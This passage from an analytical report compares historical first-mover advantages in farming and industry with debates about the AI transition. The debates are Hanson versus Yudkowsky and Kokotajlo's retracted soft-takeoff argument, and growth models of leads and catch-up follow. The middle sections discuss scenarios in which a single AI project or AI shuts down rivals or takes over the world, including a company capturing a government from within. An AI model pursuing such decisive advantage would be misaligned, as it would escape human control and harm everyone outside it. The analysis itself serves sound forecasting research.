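| Indian subcontinent | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Western Europe | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Americas | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.47 |

The figures for the year 0 are especially rough. They are based on an archaeological atlas that covers only prehistoric societies, so the researchers gave every area with a written history the top score. Even so, by 1500 Western Europe had gone from well behind the Middle East to well ahead of it, and both were still far ahead of the Americas.

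*Western Reversal Since the Neolithic* traces this change to when farming began. Olsson and Paik use "the West" to mean the zone that got farming from the Fertile Crescent, which includes Europe, the Middle East and North Africa. Within that zone, places that took up farming earlier are poorer today. The pattern appears across about 60 countries and in two finer sets of about 280 and 1,400 regions. It was already emerging before Europeans had colonies.

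This is compatible with the positive slope for the world as a whole. The worldwide line slopes upward mainly because Europe and East Asia took up farming before most of Africa, Oceania and the Americas did, and are richer today. The line for the western zone alone slopes downward because people in Iraq and Syria were farming long before people in Britain and Denmark, and are poorer today. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The broad zone where farming started early pulled ahead of the rest of the world, but within that zone the first farmers fell behind people who had learned from them.

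Olsson and Paik's explanation is that early farming regions developed autocratic states in which a small elite took much of what others produced, while regions that took up farming later had more equal societies with stronger property rights. Archaeologists have found little sign of growing inequality between households during the first 2,000 years of farming, so if this explanation is right, the damage came from the states that followed. There are many other possible explanations, including exhausted soils, the Mongol invasions and the shift of trade to the Atlantic, and a correlation between dates and incomes is not enough to tell which is right.

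### Neighbours are not independent evidence

All these results share a weakness. Countries resemble their neighbours in income, climate, religion and history, so ten neighbouring countries that are all rich and all took up farming at about the same time may amount to one piece of evidence. An ordinary regression treats them as ten, which makes the result look far more certain than it is.

In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly generated random numbers that varied smoothly across a map, so that nearby places had similar values, and then used one meaningless map to predict another. The relationship often appeared overwhelmingly statistically significant. Kelly then examined 27 published studies claiming that the distant past still affects the present. In most of them, the fit often improved when Kelly replaced the historical variable with similar random numbers.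 In a follow-up covering 25 studies, making simple adjustments for broad geographical trends typically cut the estimated effects by more than half and left most of the well-known results statistically insignificant.

Defenders of this research reply that real historical causes also cluster geographically. An empire governs a connected territory, so a correction that removes every broad regional pattern will also remove the real effects of having belonged to an empire. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that an effect is zero, but it doesn't make the original findings certain again. Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson (2024) have since shown that when values drift strongly across space, the usual corrections for clustering still leave spurious results looking significant. They propose tests for the problem and ways around it, such as comparing places with their near neighbours.

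The results for the 1500 technology scores are more robust than most. Comin and colleagues allowed for shared sources of information among neighbouring countries, and when they compared countries only with others on the same continent, the coefficient on ancestral technology fell from 3.26 to 2.21 but remained clearly positive. Migration also helps separate the influence of ancestry from that of neighbours, because it moved people away from their old neighbours. Australians of British descent, for example, live far from Britain but have similar incomes to people there. However, European settlers mostly chose temperate places, so their destinations were not random as they would be in an experiment.

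Kelly's objection is a bigger problem for the reversal within the West. Farming spread from the Fertile Crescent at a fairly steady pace, so the date a place adopted it roughly measures its distance from there. Anything else that changes steadily from south-east to north-west, such as rainfall or access to the Atlantic, would produce the same correlation. Dividing the map into 1,400 regions does not help, because they all lie along the same south-east to north-west gradient. Western Europe certainly overtook the Near East, but it is much less certain that the date of farming had anything to do with it.

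### Galor's deep roots

Galor's *Unified Growth Theory* (2025) gives the most ambitious account of why the distant past should matter. It starts from the same feedback between population and technology as Kremer's model. Eventually technology changed so quickly that workers needed schooling to keep up. Parents had fewer children and spent more on educating each one, and income per person at last began to grow.

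This account implies that regressions on income per person are the wrong way to measure what regions gained from farming early. If population growth absorbed the gains from better techniques until the industrial era, as Galor argues with cross-country evidence from the years 1 to 1500, a region that took up farming early could have gained a much larger share of world output without its people being any richer, as China and India did. Putterman did find that an early start helps to explain income in 1500, but income estimates for that date are largely conjecture.

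Galor traces present inequality mainly to when each society escaped stagnation, rather than to how fast it grew afterwards. The arithmetic makes this plausible. If one country starts growing at 2 percent a year a century before another, it is about seven times as rich by the time the second one starts, and it stays that far ahead if both then grow at that rate.

Institutions, culture, geography and colonial rule all affected when countries escaped stagnation. In Galor's view, early farming helped for thousands of years, but its benefits faded in the modern era because places that were good at farming kept specialising in it, and farming passed on few new techniques to the rest of the economy. Colonial trade had a similar effect. Industrial countries specialised in goods that needed skilled workers, which encouraged education and smaller families. Their trading partners specialised in goods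 that needed unskilled labour, which delayed both changes. If that is right, trade with the first industrial countries was enough to hold others back, even without tariffs or military force.

Other parts of the theory have thinner support. Galor argues that over thousands of years, people inclined to invest in their children had more descendants, which spread the inclination and sped up innovation. The evidence includes genealogies of nearly half a million descendants of settlers in Quebec, where founders with moderately sized families had more descendants after four generations than founders with very large ones. But this finding comes from a colony with abundant land, and it does not show that such inclinations differ between countries or help explain which industrialized first.

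### Techniques that reach everyone

The link from technology to income is easier to study in the last two centuries because there are annual records of measures such as railway traffic, electricity output and telephones. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn used such records for 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, long enough for the world economy to double three times at Hanson's rate for the industrial mode. The delay was shorter for newer technologies. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

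If adoption delays alone explained income gaps, shorter delays should have brought incomes closer together. To explain why incomes diverged instead, Comin and Martí Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separated the adoption lag from the intensity of use, which a simple adoption date does not distinguish. The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. The intensity of use is how much of the technology the country ends up using relative to the size of its economy. On a graph of use over time, a longer lag moves a country's curve to the right, and lower intensity moves it down.

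Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries' adoption lags had moved closer to those of rich countries, but the gap in intensity of use had widened. In their model, lags explain a significant part of the divergence in incomes in the nineteenth century, and intensity explains the divergence in the twentieth. In an earlier version of the paper, the two together accounted for 80 percent of the divergence since 1820. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how technology raises output. Causation also runs the other way, since people in poor countries have fewer cars and telephones partly because they are poor.

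A technique can reach every country while incomes move apart. Suppose that workers in two countries each produce one unit a day, and both countries get a machine in the same year that lets its users produce five. If 80 percent of workers in the first country use it and 20 percent in the second do, average output rises to 4.2 units in the first and 1.8 in the second. Both are better off, but the first is now 2.3 times as rich as the second. If the same thing happens with a few more inventions, the gap becomes enormous. India, for example, had cotton mills for decades while its industrial output per person stayed far below Britain's.

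This is hard to reconcile with Galor's emphasis on the date of escape, because many countries had the techniques of the industrial era for decades without growing like industrial countries. The two accounts are compatible if a society escapes stagnation only once most of its people use modern techniques, but then the date its first factory opened is a poor guide to when it escaped.

It also limits what the older statistics can predict. The scores for 1000 BC, the year 0 and 1500 record only whether anyone in a territory used a technique, which was a meaningful difference when whole continents lacked iron or writing. Over the last century, new techniques have reached nearly every country quickly, so Comin and colleagues expect past technology to matter differently in future. Low intensity need not be permanent. China's score of 0.33 in the last column of the table means that, on average, it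 used a modern technology about as much as the United States had when a third of the time since the technology's invention had passed. The newest data behind that score are from 2002, and China has since become the world's largest economy at purchasing power parity.

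## Comparing the transitions: whether first movers gained less each time

The first farmers and the first industrialists were small minorities, and people almost everywhere eventually imitated them. In June 2008 Hanson placed these two transitions in a longer sequence and used it to predict that the next first mover would gain only a moderate advantage. The prediction became part of his long argument with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether a single AI project could leave everyone else behind.

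### Hanson's argument from earlier transitions

Hanson (2008), in *Outside View of Singularity*, forecasts the effects of powerful AI by asking how similar events turned out, which psychologists call taking an outside view. He avoids the inside view, which means imagining in detail how an event will unfold, because planners who take it tend to be overconfident. For comparison, he chooses four jumps in the growth rate: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago.

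His argument can be put in four steps:

1. These transitions form a class, and the next one will probably resemble them.
2. First movers gained less from each transition than from the one before.
3. The causes of that decline are mostly lasting trends.
4. The next transition should therefore bring only moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

Hanson suggests three reasons why first movers gained less each time. Fewer generations now pass each time the economy doubles, so a lineage with a head start has less chance to outbreed the others. People have become better at sharing information, so an insight can spread without its holders displacing anyone. And economies depend more on one another, which makes it harder for a small group to push its partners aside.

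Hanson had set out the evidence for the decline a day earlier, in *History of Transition Inequality*. One lineage of multicellular organisms, probably a tiny one, came to dominate much of life on Earth. Everyone alive descends from human populations that at times numbered a few thousand at most, and later migrants out of Africa almost completely displaced earlier ones. Farmers did less well, contributing 20 to 50 percent to later populations in Europe, Africa and Bali by Hanson's estimate.

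For industry, he noted that Western Europe had about 18 percent of the world's people in 1500 and thought it unlikely that more than half of people today descend from them. He concluded that Western Europeans had multiplied their share of descendants by less than 2.5. (Half divided by 18 percent is nearly 2.8, and on Maddison's population figures, which give Western Europe 13 percent in 1500, the ceiling would be 3.8.)

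### A class with two well-documented members

First movers' gains would fall with each of the four transitions by chance only one time in 24. Most of this trend could be explained by the fact that outsiders could copy the later two transitions but not the two oldest. A chimpanzee cannot acquire a human brain by watching humans. First movers may have gained so much less from farming than from being human simply because foragers could learn to plant barley too.

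That leaves only the comparison between farming and industry, where the followers could copy the leaders. Even without a trend, the second of two gains would be smaller than the first half the time. The outcomes of farming also varied enormously from place to place. In much of Europe, incoming farmers largely replaced the local people, while in the Zagros the locals took up farming. With so much variation within one transition, a modest difference between the two is weak evidence of a trend.

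These past transitions also cannot show which of them the next one will resemble. Farming and industry are the right precedents if others can copy whatever gives the next first mover its advantage. Otherwise, the alarming precedent of the rise of humans fits better.

### How the trend changes with what is counted

Hanson measured first movers' gains by counting their descendants, and by that measure they still gained less from industry than from farming. Ancient DNA has since shown that his farming figure for Europe was too low, which makes the drop steeper. Farmers' ancestry at first replaced 70 to 100 percent of the earlier ancestry there, not the 20 to 50 percent he gave, although later migrations diluted it. The correction also undermines one of his explanations. He thought locals had survived by adapting the newcomers' techniques quickly enough, which they evidently had not done in most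 of Europe.

The number of descendants is a poor measure of what the first movers gained from industry, because the Western Europeans who industrialized gained mainly in output per person. Hanson grants that they "gained more" in GDP. The early industrializers, including the United States and the other settler countries, more than doubled their share of world output between 1820 and 1950.

A commenter under *History of Transition Inequality* objected that the inequality that matters is in power, not genes. Measured by control over others, first movers gained more from the industrial transition than from the agricultural one. Early farmers spread across continents without governing them, while industrial Europe governed much of the world. In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), the historian Daniel Headrick estimated that Europeans occupied or controlled 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and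 over 84 percent in 1914, counting former colonies in the Americas in both years. Europeans had taken the first 35 percent without factories, but most of the later expansion came after they had steamships, railways and mass-produced guns.

The answer also depends on who counts as the first mover. No blacksmith, mill owner or firm took over the world through industry. The East India Company conquered Bengal, but it did so with soldiers, before the first cotton mill opened. Britain, the first industrial state, reached about 9 percent of world output. A small group of states, mostly on one continent, ruled most other peoples for a time and kept one another in check. This history is somewhat reassuring about the risk that one company will dominate the next transition, but much less reassuring for people outside the leading group of countries.

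### Whether the three causes still apply

With 25 years to a generation, one doubling took about 10,000 generations in the foraging mode, 36 in the farming mode and a little over half a generation in the industrial mode. This explains well why industrialists did not replace other peoples as farmers did, since they had no time to do so. But we can infer little from this about AI, because a company can copy a program in minutes, and thousands of copying cycles could fit into one month. Hanson admits that this cause depends on generation times and puts more trust in the other two causes.

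Information did become easier to share. European foragers rarely took up farming from their neighbours, whereas British mechanics were building mills abroad within three decades of Arkwright building his. Easier copying limited what any one leader could gain, but many countries obtained the machines and still stayed poor for more than a century.

Hanson says that Britain gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained more relative to everyone else, because mutual dependence limits how far a first mover can pull ahead of its trading partners. Maddison's output estimates do not show this pattern for the period when Britain led. Britain's share of Western European output doubled from 13 percent in 1700 to 27 percent in 1870, while Western Europe's share of world output rose only from 22 to 33 percent. Hanson is closer to right about the long run, since Britain's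 share of Western European output was back down to 16 percent by 2008. But Britain outgrew its closest trading partners for 170 years, so mutual dependence did not limit its gains much during that period.

### Head starts measured in doublings

The point about generations assumes that a first mover's lead lasts for some fixed fraction of a doubling time. The table checks this by converting historical head starts into doublings. The calculation is original to this report and uses two doubling times for each mode. The shorter ones are Hanson's, 900 years for farming and 15 for industry. The longer ones are 1,900 years for farming, from Kremer's estimate of population growth between 10,000 BC and the year 1, and 43 years for industry, from the growth of world output between 1820 and 1950.

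The farming dates are approximate. For industry, the head start is the number of years between the opening of Britain's first modern cotton-spinning mill, in 1771, and the opening of the follower's first. Japan's opened in 1867.

| First mover and follower | Head start in years | Doublings, faster rate | Doublings, slower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertile Crescent over Mexico | 1,000 to 2,000 | 1.1 to 2.2 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
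| Fertile Crescent over Britain | 4,500 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Britain over France | 7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Britain over the United States | 20 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Britain over India | 46 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Britain over Japan | 96 | 6.4 | 2.2 |

Leads over distant followers were about as long in both transitions, at roughly one to six doubling times. Leads over neighbours were much shorter. Farming advanced across Europe at about a kilometre a year, so people 30 kilometres ahead of it were about 30 years behind, or only a thirtieth of a doubling time. These few cases fit Hanson's assumption of a roughly fixed ratio between lead and doubling time. They also suggest that if industrialists displaced fewer people than farmers did, a shorter lead relative to the pace of growth was not the reason.

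A single mill is a low bar for entering the industrial mode. The United States overtook Britain in total manufacturing only in the late nineteenth century, more than a hundred years after Arkwright's mill. If followers count as entering a mode only when they use it on a large scale, every industrial lead in the table is too short.

The next table shows how long a head start would have to be to match Britain's if world output doubled every year or every month. The ranges come from the two industrial doubling times.

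| Britain's lead over | Actual lead | Equivalent if output doubles every year | Equivalent if output doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 7 years | 2 to 6 months | 5 to 14 days |
| United States | 20 years | 6 to 16 months | 2 to 6 weeks |
| India | 46 years | 1.1 to 3.1 years | 1.1 to 3.1 months |
| Japan | 96 years | 2.2 to 6.4 years | 2.2 to 6.4 months |

If output doubled every month, a company three months ahead of its rivals would lead them by three doublings, the same lead Britain had over India. But a lead in doublings is worth more to an actor that is already large. Britain produced about 5 percent of world output in 1820 and needed a little over four doublings to match the whole world's output of that year. An AI project that produces a hundred-thousandth of world output would need nearly 17, which would take almost a year and a half of monthly doubling even if no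 one else grew.

### Yudkowsky on knowledge that stays inside

Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that Hanson is extrapolating from the wrong kind of evidence. He applies an idea from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed a trade-off between unemployment and inflation and expected it to last, but when the Federal Reserve tried to exploit it by accepting more inflation, employers and workers changed their expectations and the relationship shifted. Yudkowsky likewise sees no reason why the patterns of the farming and industrial eras, when human brains did all the inventing, should survive once machines do the inventing and can improve themselves.

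In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky also complains that people who take the outside view cannot agree on what to compare AI with, a problem he calls "reference class tennis". Hanson compares AI with farming and industry. Another writer grouped it with beliefs that a new world is coming, which had supposedly never come true, and dismissed it. Yudkowsky accepts that outside views work well for this year's Christmas shopping, which is much like last year's. He trusts them far less for an event that differs more from the past cases than those cases differ from one another.

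This is a fair criticism of Hanson's precise forecasts, such as a new doubling time of a week to a month, but it does less to weaken the comparison itself. Yudkowsky makes historical comparisons too, and his best argument is one of them.

He asks why the leading country does not pull further and further ahead if knowledge makes it easier to produce more knowledge. His answer is that knowledge crosses borders. When he was writing, China's economy was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia's by about 3 percent, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. The ancestors of humans, by contrast, kept pulling away from chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. The gains of an AI system that improves itself might also not spread to others.

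Kremer's isolated continents support the first half of this, because the technological gap grew for thousands of years where rising seas stopped knowledge from crossing. But Yudkowsky makes catching up sound too automatic. Many poor countries had access to the same knowledge as China but still grew more slowly than rich countries for most of the twentieth century.

He describes two extreme scenarios for AI. In the local one, a few secretive projects build systems too different to exchange improvements easily. One project finds an advance the others lack, and its growth speeds up so sharply that a week's lead becomes enough for it to shut down or restrict every rival. In the global one, many similar systems trade improvements freely. Each gets most of its progress from the others, selling an innovation pays better than hiding it, and those who fall behind can catch up cheaply.

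Yudkowsky expects something nearer the local extreme, mainly because he thinks the returns to improving one's own intelligence will be very large. His first argument is that he sees no sign in the evolution of human intelligence that each improvement took natural selection much longer than the last. But he regards the size of the returns for AI as an open question. He also points out that even the global version could leave people behind, because AI systems might trade improvements among themselves that nobody can install in a human brain.

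### Hanson's answer

In a 2008 blog exchange with Yudkowsky, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), Hanson expected the next jump in growth to be worldwide unless the barriers to sharing information were more like the one between humans and chimpanzees than those of the farming and industrial eras. He and Yudkowsky agreed about what secrecy would lead to but disagreed about how likely it was. A commenter on *Outside View of Singularity* had already argued that AI would be harder to copy than farming or machinery because its owner can keep the code on a server. In 2025, researchers were still debating whether AI companies could keep their secrets.

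Hanson's favourite counterexample to the idea of a runaway project is the work of Douglas Engelbart, an American computer engineer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The team produced the mouse and early forms of hypertext and video conferencing, and demonstrated them publicly in 1968. Hanson argues that if better tools were enough for a runaway lead, this team should have had one. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation is that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones come from a wide community of builders and users.

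Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools improved only a small part of the work. Suppose a team makes one of its tools 50 percent better. If that tool accounts for 5 percent of the team's performance, the team improves by 2.5 percent, which may be too little to lead to another improvement. If the tool accounts for half of the team's performance, the gain is 25 percent. Similarly, a team that produces only 1 percent of the progress it uses gains half a percent from a 50 percent rise in its own productivity.

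This arithmetic is more useful than either man's analogies because it identifies something people could measure. A project can pull far ahead of its rivals only if it produces a large part of the progress it depends on. Neither Britain nor Engelbart came close to doing that for long. Yudkowsky expects a self-improving AI to do it because the AI would be doing the research that improves it.

Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent, and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10 percent. These figures cover only the most extreme outcome. Hanson thought the next transition was more likely to come from software copies of human brains, and he expected the leading project to be not much more than a year ahead. He thought the project would sell its copies because the revenue would be irresistible, and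 that buyers would need months or years to reorganise around them. He allowed that a leading nation in that scenario might dominate the world as much as Britain once did.

That is a large concession, and Hanson's own growth rates make it larger. He expected such an economy to take between a month and a year to double, so a one-year lead would span one to twelve doublings. Twelve is nearly twice the longest lead in the historical table. His moderate outcome therefore depends heavily on the leader choosing to sell early, before growth reaches full speed.

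Hanson still held this view in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), where he said the sudden local scenario had a nonzero probability but that people overestimated it. He argued that most innovation consists of many small steps. In a record of the best locomotives from about 1800 onward, for example, the largest jumps made up a small fraction of the total improvement. This is good evidence against a single decisive discovery, but weaker evidence against a project that makes thousands of small improvements and publishes none of them.

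### Kokotajlo's argument and its withdrawal

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a runaway leader is possible even without a sudden jump. He accepts Paul Christiano's forecast that the transition to advanced AI will be like the industrial revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster.

At several points in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860, when navies had iron-hulled steamships. A 30-year lead would therefore have been decisive in the industrial era. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough, and technology projects already get that far ahead of one another.

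A leader would also have to keep its lead. Kokotajlo imagined projects that each make discoveries and either publish them for every project to use or keep them for themselves. The project with the most hidden discoveries is then ahead of every other, even though the rest of the world discovers more in total. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because humans would still be doing the leaking and spying, and he thought rich investors would support a secretive company for several years. Britain had failed to keep its techniques secret because a whole economy leaks far more than one project does. He put the chance that one project or AI would gain the ability to take over the world at 30 percent or more.

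In January 2021 Kokotajlo announced that the argument contained a major mistake. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. The two are related by a simple formula:

lead in years = (ideas the leader has and the follower lacks) / (ideas the follower gains per year)

Suppose the leader has 100 hidden ideas and its follower gains 50 new ideas a year, so the follower is two years behind. If research then becomes ten times faster everywhere, the follower gains 500 ideas a year, and the same 100 ideas give the leader a lead of about ten weeks. To stay two years ahead, the leader would need 1,000 hidden ideas.

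Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If nine tenths of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind supplied most of both cars' acceleration, and the gap in time shrinks. Keeping a three-year lead while progress becomes ten times faster is then almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been during the twentieth century.

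One reader asked whether the ability to take over might depend on how many ideas ahead the leader is, rather than how many years. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". But the original argument still fails if the lead is measured in ideas. If a thirty-year lead at the old pace was decisive, the leader needs thirty years' worth of ideas at that pace, and a project three years ahead today has only a tenth of them.

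With this correction, the outcome depends on how much of its own progress the leader produces, as in the Engelbart dispute. Kokotajlo thinks a single corporation with 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive lead. He also still thinks such a lead is "probably" more likely this time than in the past, because leaks may not speed up as much as research does.

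Christiano agreed that a major power might one day pull far enough ahead of the others technologically to win a war easily, and that faster growth would shorten the time this takes, but he had always doubted that a company could get so far ahead. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He was imagining a company that takes over the United States government from within, through lobbying and activism aided by advanced technology, not one that goes to war with it.

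## Growth models: when a lead shrinks, lasts or grows

The central question in the dispute over Kokotajlo's essay was whether followers learn fast enough to keep up with a leader that is speeding up. Economists study such questions with models of a few equations that describe how an economy's growth depends on its own size and on what others already know. These models show which assumptions affect the result, though not which are true. Changing one assumption can often turn a fading lead into a permanent one.

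### Constant growth rates

In the simplest case, a leading country and the rest of the world each grow at a constant percentage rate. Let s be the leader's world share, s₀ its share at the start, g₁ the leader's growth rate and g₂ everyone else's. After t years

s / (1 − s) = s₀ / (1 − s₀) · e^((g₁ − g₂)t)

The left side is the leader's output divided by everyone else's. If the two growth rates are equal, the last factor is 1 and the leader's share never changes. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of an American economy eight times the size of Britain's, which stays eight times the size if both grow at the same rate. This holds however fast they grow. Even if every economy doubled every month, the leader's share would stay the same.

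If the leader grows faster than the rest of the world, its share of output rises for as long as that advantage lasts. A country with 25 percent of world output produces a third as much as all other countries combined, so its output has to triple relative to theirs to reach half of the world total. That takes about 110 years with a growth advantage of one percentage point a year, and about 11 with ten points. Reaching 90 percent takes about 330 years with the smaller advantage and 33 with the larger. A company that starts with a hundred-thousandth of world output would need 115 years to reach half, even with a ten-point advantage.

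The same formula can be applied to Maddison's shares to measure past growth advantages. Britain outgrew the rest of the world by an average of 0.7 percentage points a year from 1700 to 1870, and the United States did so by 2.3 points from 1820 to 1950. Neither advantage lasted. If they had, the United States would have passed half of world output in the early 1990s, and Britain would do so around 2200. China, a follower, then outgrew the rest of the world by 2.6 points a year from 1950 to 2008. The formula doesn't explain why one country grows faster than another or what eventually ends that faster growth.

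### Growth that speeds up with size

Suppose instead that a country's growth rate is proportional to its own output, so that an economy of size Y grows at a rate of kY. Each doubling of output doubles the growth rate. Starting from Y₀, output after t years is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

The denominator reaches zero when t equals 1/(kY₀), so output becomes infinite at a finite date, as in Roodman's model. The equation can therefore describe growth only until growth meets some limit. Forethought uses it to illustrate how a large economy could leave smaller ones behind.

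If k is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, the larger one initially grows at 2 percent a year and the smaller at 1 percent. After 40 years their outputs are 10 and 1.67, so the ratio has risen from 2 to 6. After 49 years the outputs are 100 and 1.96, and the ratio is 51. The larger country's share of their combined output has risen from 67 to 98 percent, although both countries follow the same law and neither has harmed the other.

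The smaller country is always 50 years behind. It reaches an output of 2, where the larger country began, in year 50. As with Kokotajlo's two cars, the lead in time stays the same but comes to represent far more output. If some limit stopped both economies at an output of 100, the larger country would reach it in year 49 and the smaller one in year 99, after which they would be equal. The gap would be permanent only if the leader used its decades of dominance to hold the follower back or to take resources that the follower needs.

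Growth in this equation also accelerates faster than history supports. The equation doubles the growth rate when output doubles, while on Roodman's preferred estimate a doubling of world output raises the growth rate by nearly half. If each country's growth rate follows that estimate instead, and the larger country again starts at 2 percent growth, the larger country still pulls away, but more slowly. It takes 80 years to reach an output of 100 and is then about 19 times the size of the smaller country, instead of 51 times.

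The result assumes that each country's growth depends only on its own output, with no trade or learning between the two. That was roughly true of Kremer's isolated continents. But if two countries pool everything, so that both grow at a rate set by their combined output, growth accelerates for both and the ratio stays at 2.

Whether AI would make growth superexponential is a separate dispute, and a resource in fixed supply could keep growth exponential. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) models an economy in which machines can replace all labour but the amount of land is fixed. Output then grows exponentially, at a rate equal to the growth rate of technology divided by land's share of income. If land earns 5 percent of income, output grows 20 times as fast as technology improves. Shares of world output would then follow the formula for constant rates, but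 small differences in technology growth would matter much more. A country whose technology improved a tenth of a percentage point a year faster than other countries' would outgrow them by two points a year, compared with about 0.15 points in an ordinary economy where machines and buildings earn a third of income.

### Catching up by copying

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, wrote down the standard model of catching up. They were interested in education, and their main evidence was that better-educated American farmers took up profitable new methods sooner. In their model, T is the best technology that anyone knows how to use and A is the technology a follower actually uses:

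(growth rate of A) = φ · (T − A) / A

The term φ is the speed of adoption, which rises with education. A follower that is far behind has a lot to copy and improves quickly. As it gets closer, there is less left to copy, and it slows down until it is improving at the same rate as the best technology. If T grows at a constant rate λ, the gap settles at

(T − A) / A = λ / φ

Suppose the best technology improves by 2 percent a year and φ is 5 percent. The gap settles at 0.4, so the best technology is 1.4 times as productive as the follower's. If progress speeds up to 10 percent a year and φ doesn't change, the gap widens to 2 and the best technology becomes three times as productive. The follower ends up further behind but also improves by 10 percent a year. If φ also rises fivefold, to 25 percent, the gap stays at 0.4.

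Nelson and Phelps also tried a simpler version, in which followers use the best technology from a fixed number of years ago. With a 17-year delay, the ratio is again 1.4 when progress is 2 percent a year, but it rises to 5.5 when progress is 10 percent. They thought a fixed delay unreasonable, because people have more reason to adopt new techniques quickly when those techniques are more profitable. In their preferred version, the faster progress shortens the delay from 17 years to 11.

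Neither version lets a follower drop out altogether. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, applied the model to countries and compared it with one in which a country can be too far behind to copy well:

(growth rate of the follower's productivity) = g + c · (1 − A / A_L)

Here g is the growth that the follower's own innovation produces, A_L is the leader's productivity, and c is the most that copying can add to the follower's growth. If the leader grows faster than g and c together, the follower keeps falling further behind. Suppose g is 0.5 percent and c is 3 percent. When the leader grows at 2 percent, the follower settles at half the leader's productivity. When the leader grows at 10 percent, the follower can grow at most 3.5 percent, and its productivity relative to the leader's shrinks toward zero. With the same numbers, under Nelson and Phelps's form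 of copying, the leader would end up only a little over four times as productive as the follower.

The two equations look almost the same, so choosing between them requires data. Benhabib and Spiegel fitted a general version to 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, and the results favoured the one that allows countries to fall behind permanently. They estimated that adults in a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 for its productivity to gain on that of the United States. Of the 27 countries below this threshold, 22 fell further behind. This is a check on the model rather than an independent test, because they estimated the threshold from the same countries. Schooling may also partly reflect other advantages, such as stable government. By 1995 the threshold had risen slightly, and only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it.

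### Copying a leader that is accelerating

Nelson and Phelps assumed that the best technology improves at a constant rate. Their catch-up term can also go into the superexponential model, although neither they nor Forethought combined the two. Let the larger country, with output Y₁, grow from its own output as before. The smaller country's output, Y₂, now rises each year by

kY₂² + c(Y₁ − Y₂)

where c is the speed of copying. The ratio between the two countries narrows while kY₂ is less than c, that is, while the smaller country's home-grown growth rate is below the speed of copying. After that, the ratio widens again.

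The table uses the same two countries as before. c stays at 5 percent in the fourth column, while in the last column it is always half the larger country's growth rate, so copying speeds up along with discovery.

| Year | Output of the larger country | Ratio without copying | Ratio with copying at a constant speed | Ratio with copying that speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 3 | 1.3 | 2 |
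| 40 | 10 | 6 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 45 | 20 | 11 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 49 | 100 | 51 | 2.5 | 2 |

Copying at a constant speed greatly delays the runaway. The smaller country gains ground for about 34 years. In year 49 the ratio is 2.5, compared with 51 without copying, but by then the larger country is pulling away quickly. If copying speeds up with discovery, it prevents the runaway completely, even when the copying is fairly slow. If c were a tenth of the leader's growth rate, for example, the ratio would rise toward 10 and go no higher.

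So whether a runaway is possible depends on whether copying speeds up as much as discovery, not just on whether copying happens. Kokotajlo doubts that leaks and spying would speed up that much. The calculation favors the follower by assuming that copied techniques raise output at once. A real country would first have to build the factories.

### Lucas's model of late starters

Lucas (2000), in *Some Macroeconomics for the 21st Century*, simplified an earlier model by the economist Robert Tamura to ask what happens if countries start industrial growth at different dates. All countries begin equally poor. One starts growing at a steady rate in 1800, and the others stagnate until, in some later year, chance sets each of them off too. A country that has started grows at the leader's rate plus a bonus for being behind:

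(growth rate of income per person) = α + β · ln(leader's income / own income)

In this example, the leader grows at 2 percent a year and β is 2.5 percent. A country that starts in 1900, when the leader is 7.4 times as rich, grows at 7 percent at first and slows down as it catches up. The table shows the ratio of the leader's income to that of countries with four different starting dates.

| Year | Started in 1850 | Started in 1900 | Started in 1950 | Started in 2000 |
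|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1900 | 1.3 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 1950 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 20 | 20 |
| 2000 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 55 |
| 2050 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

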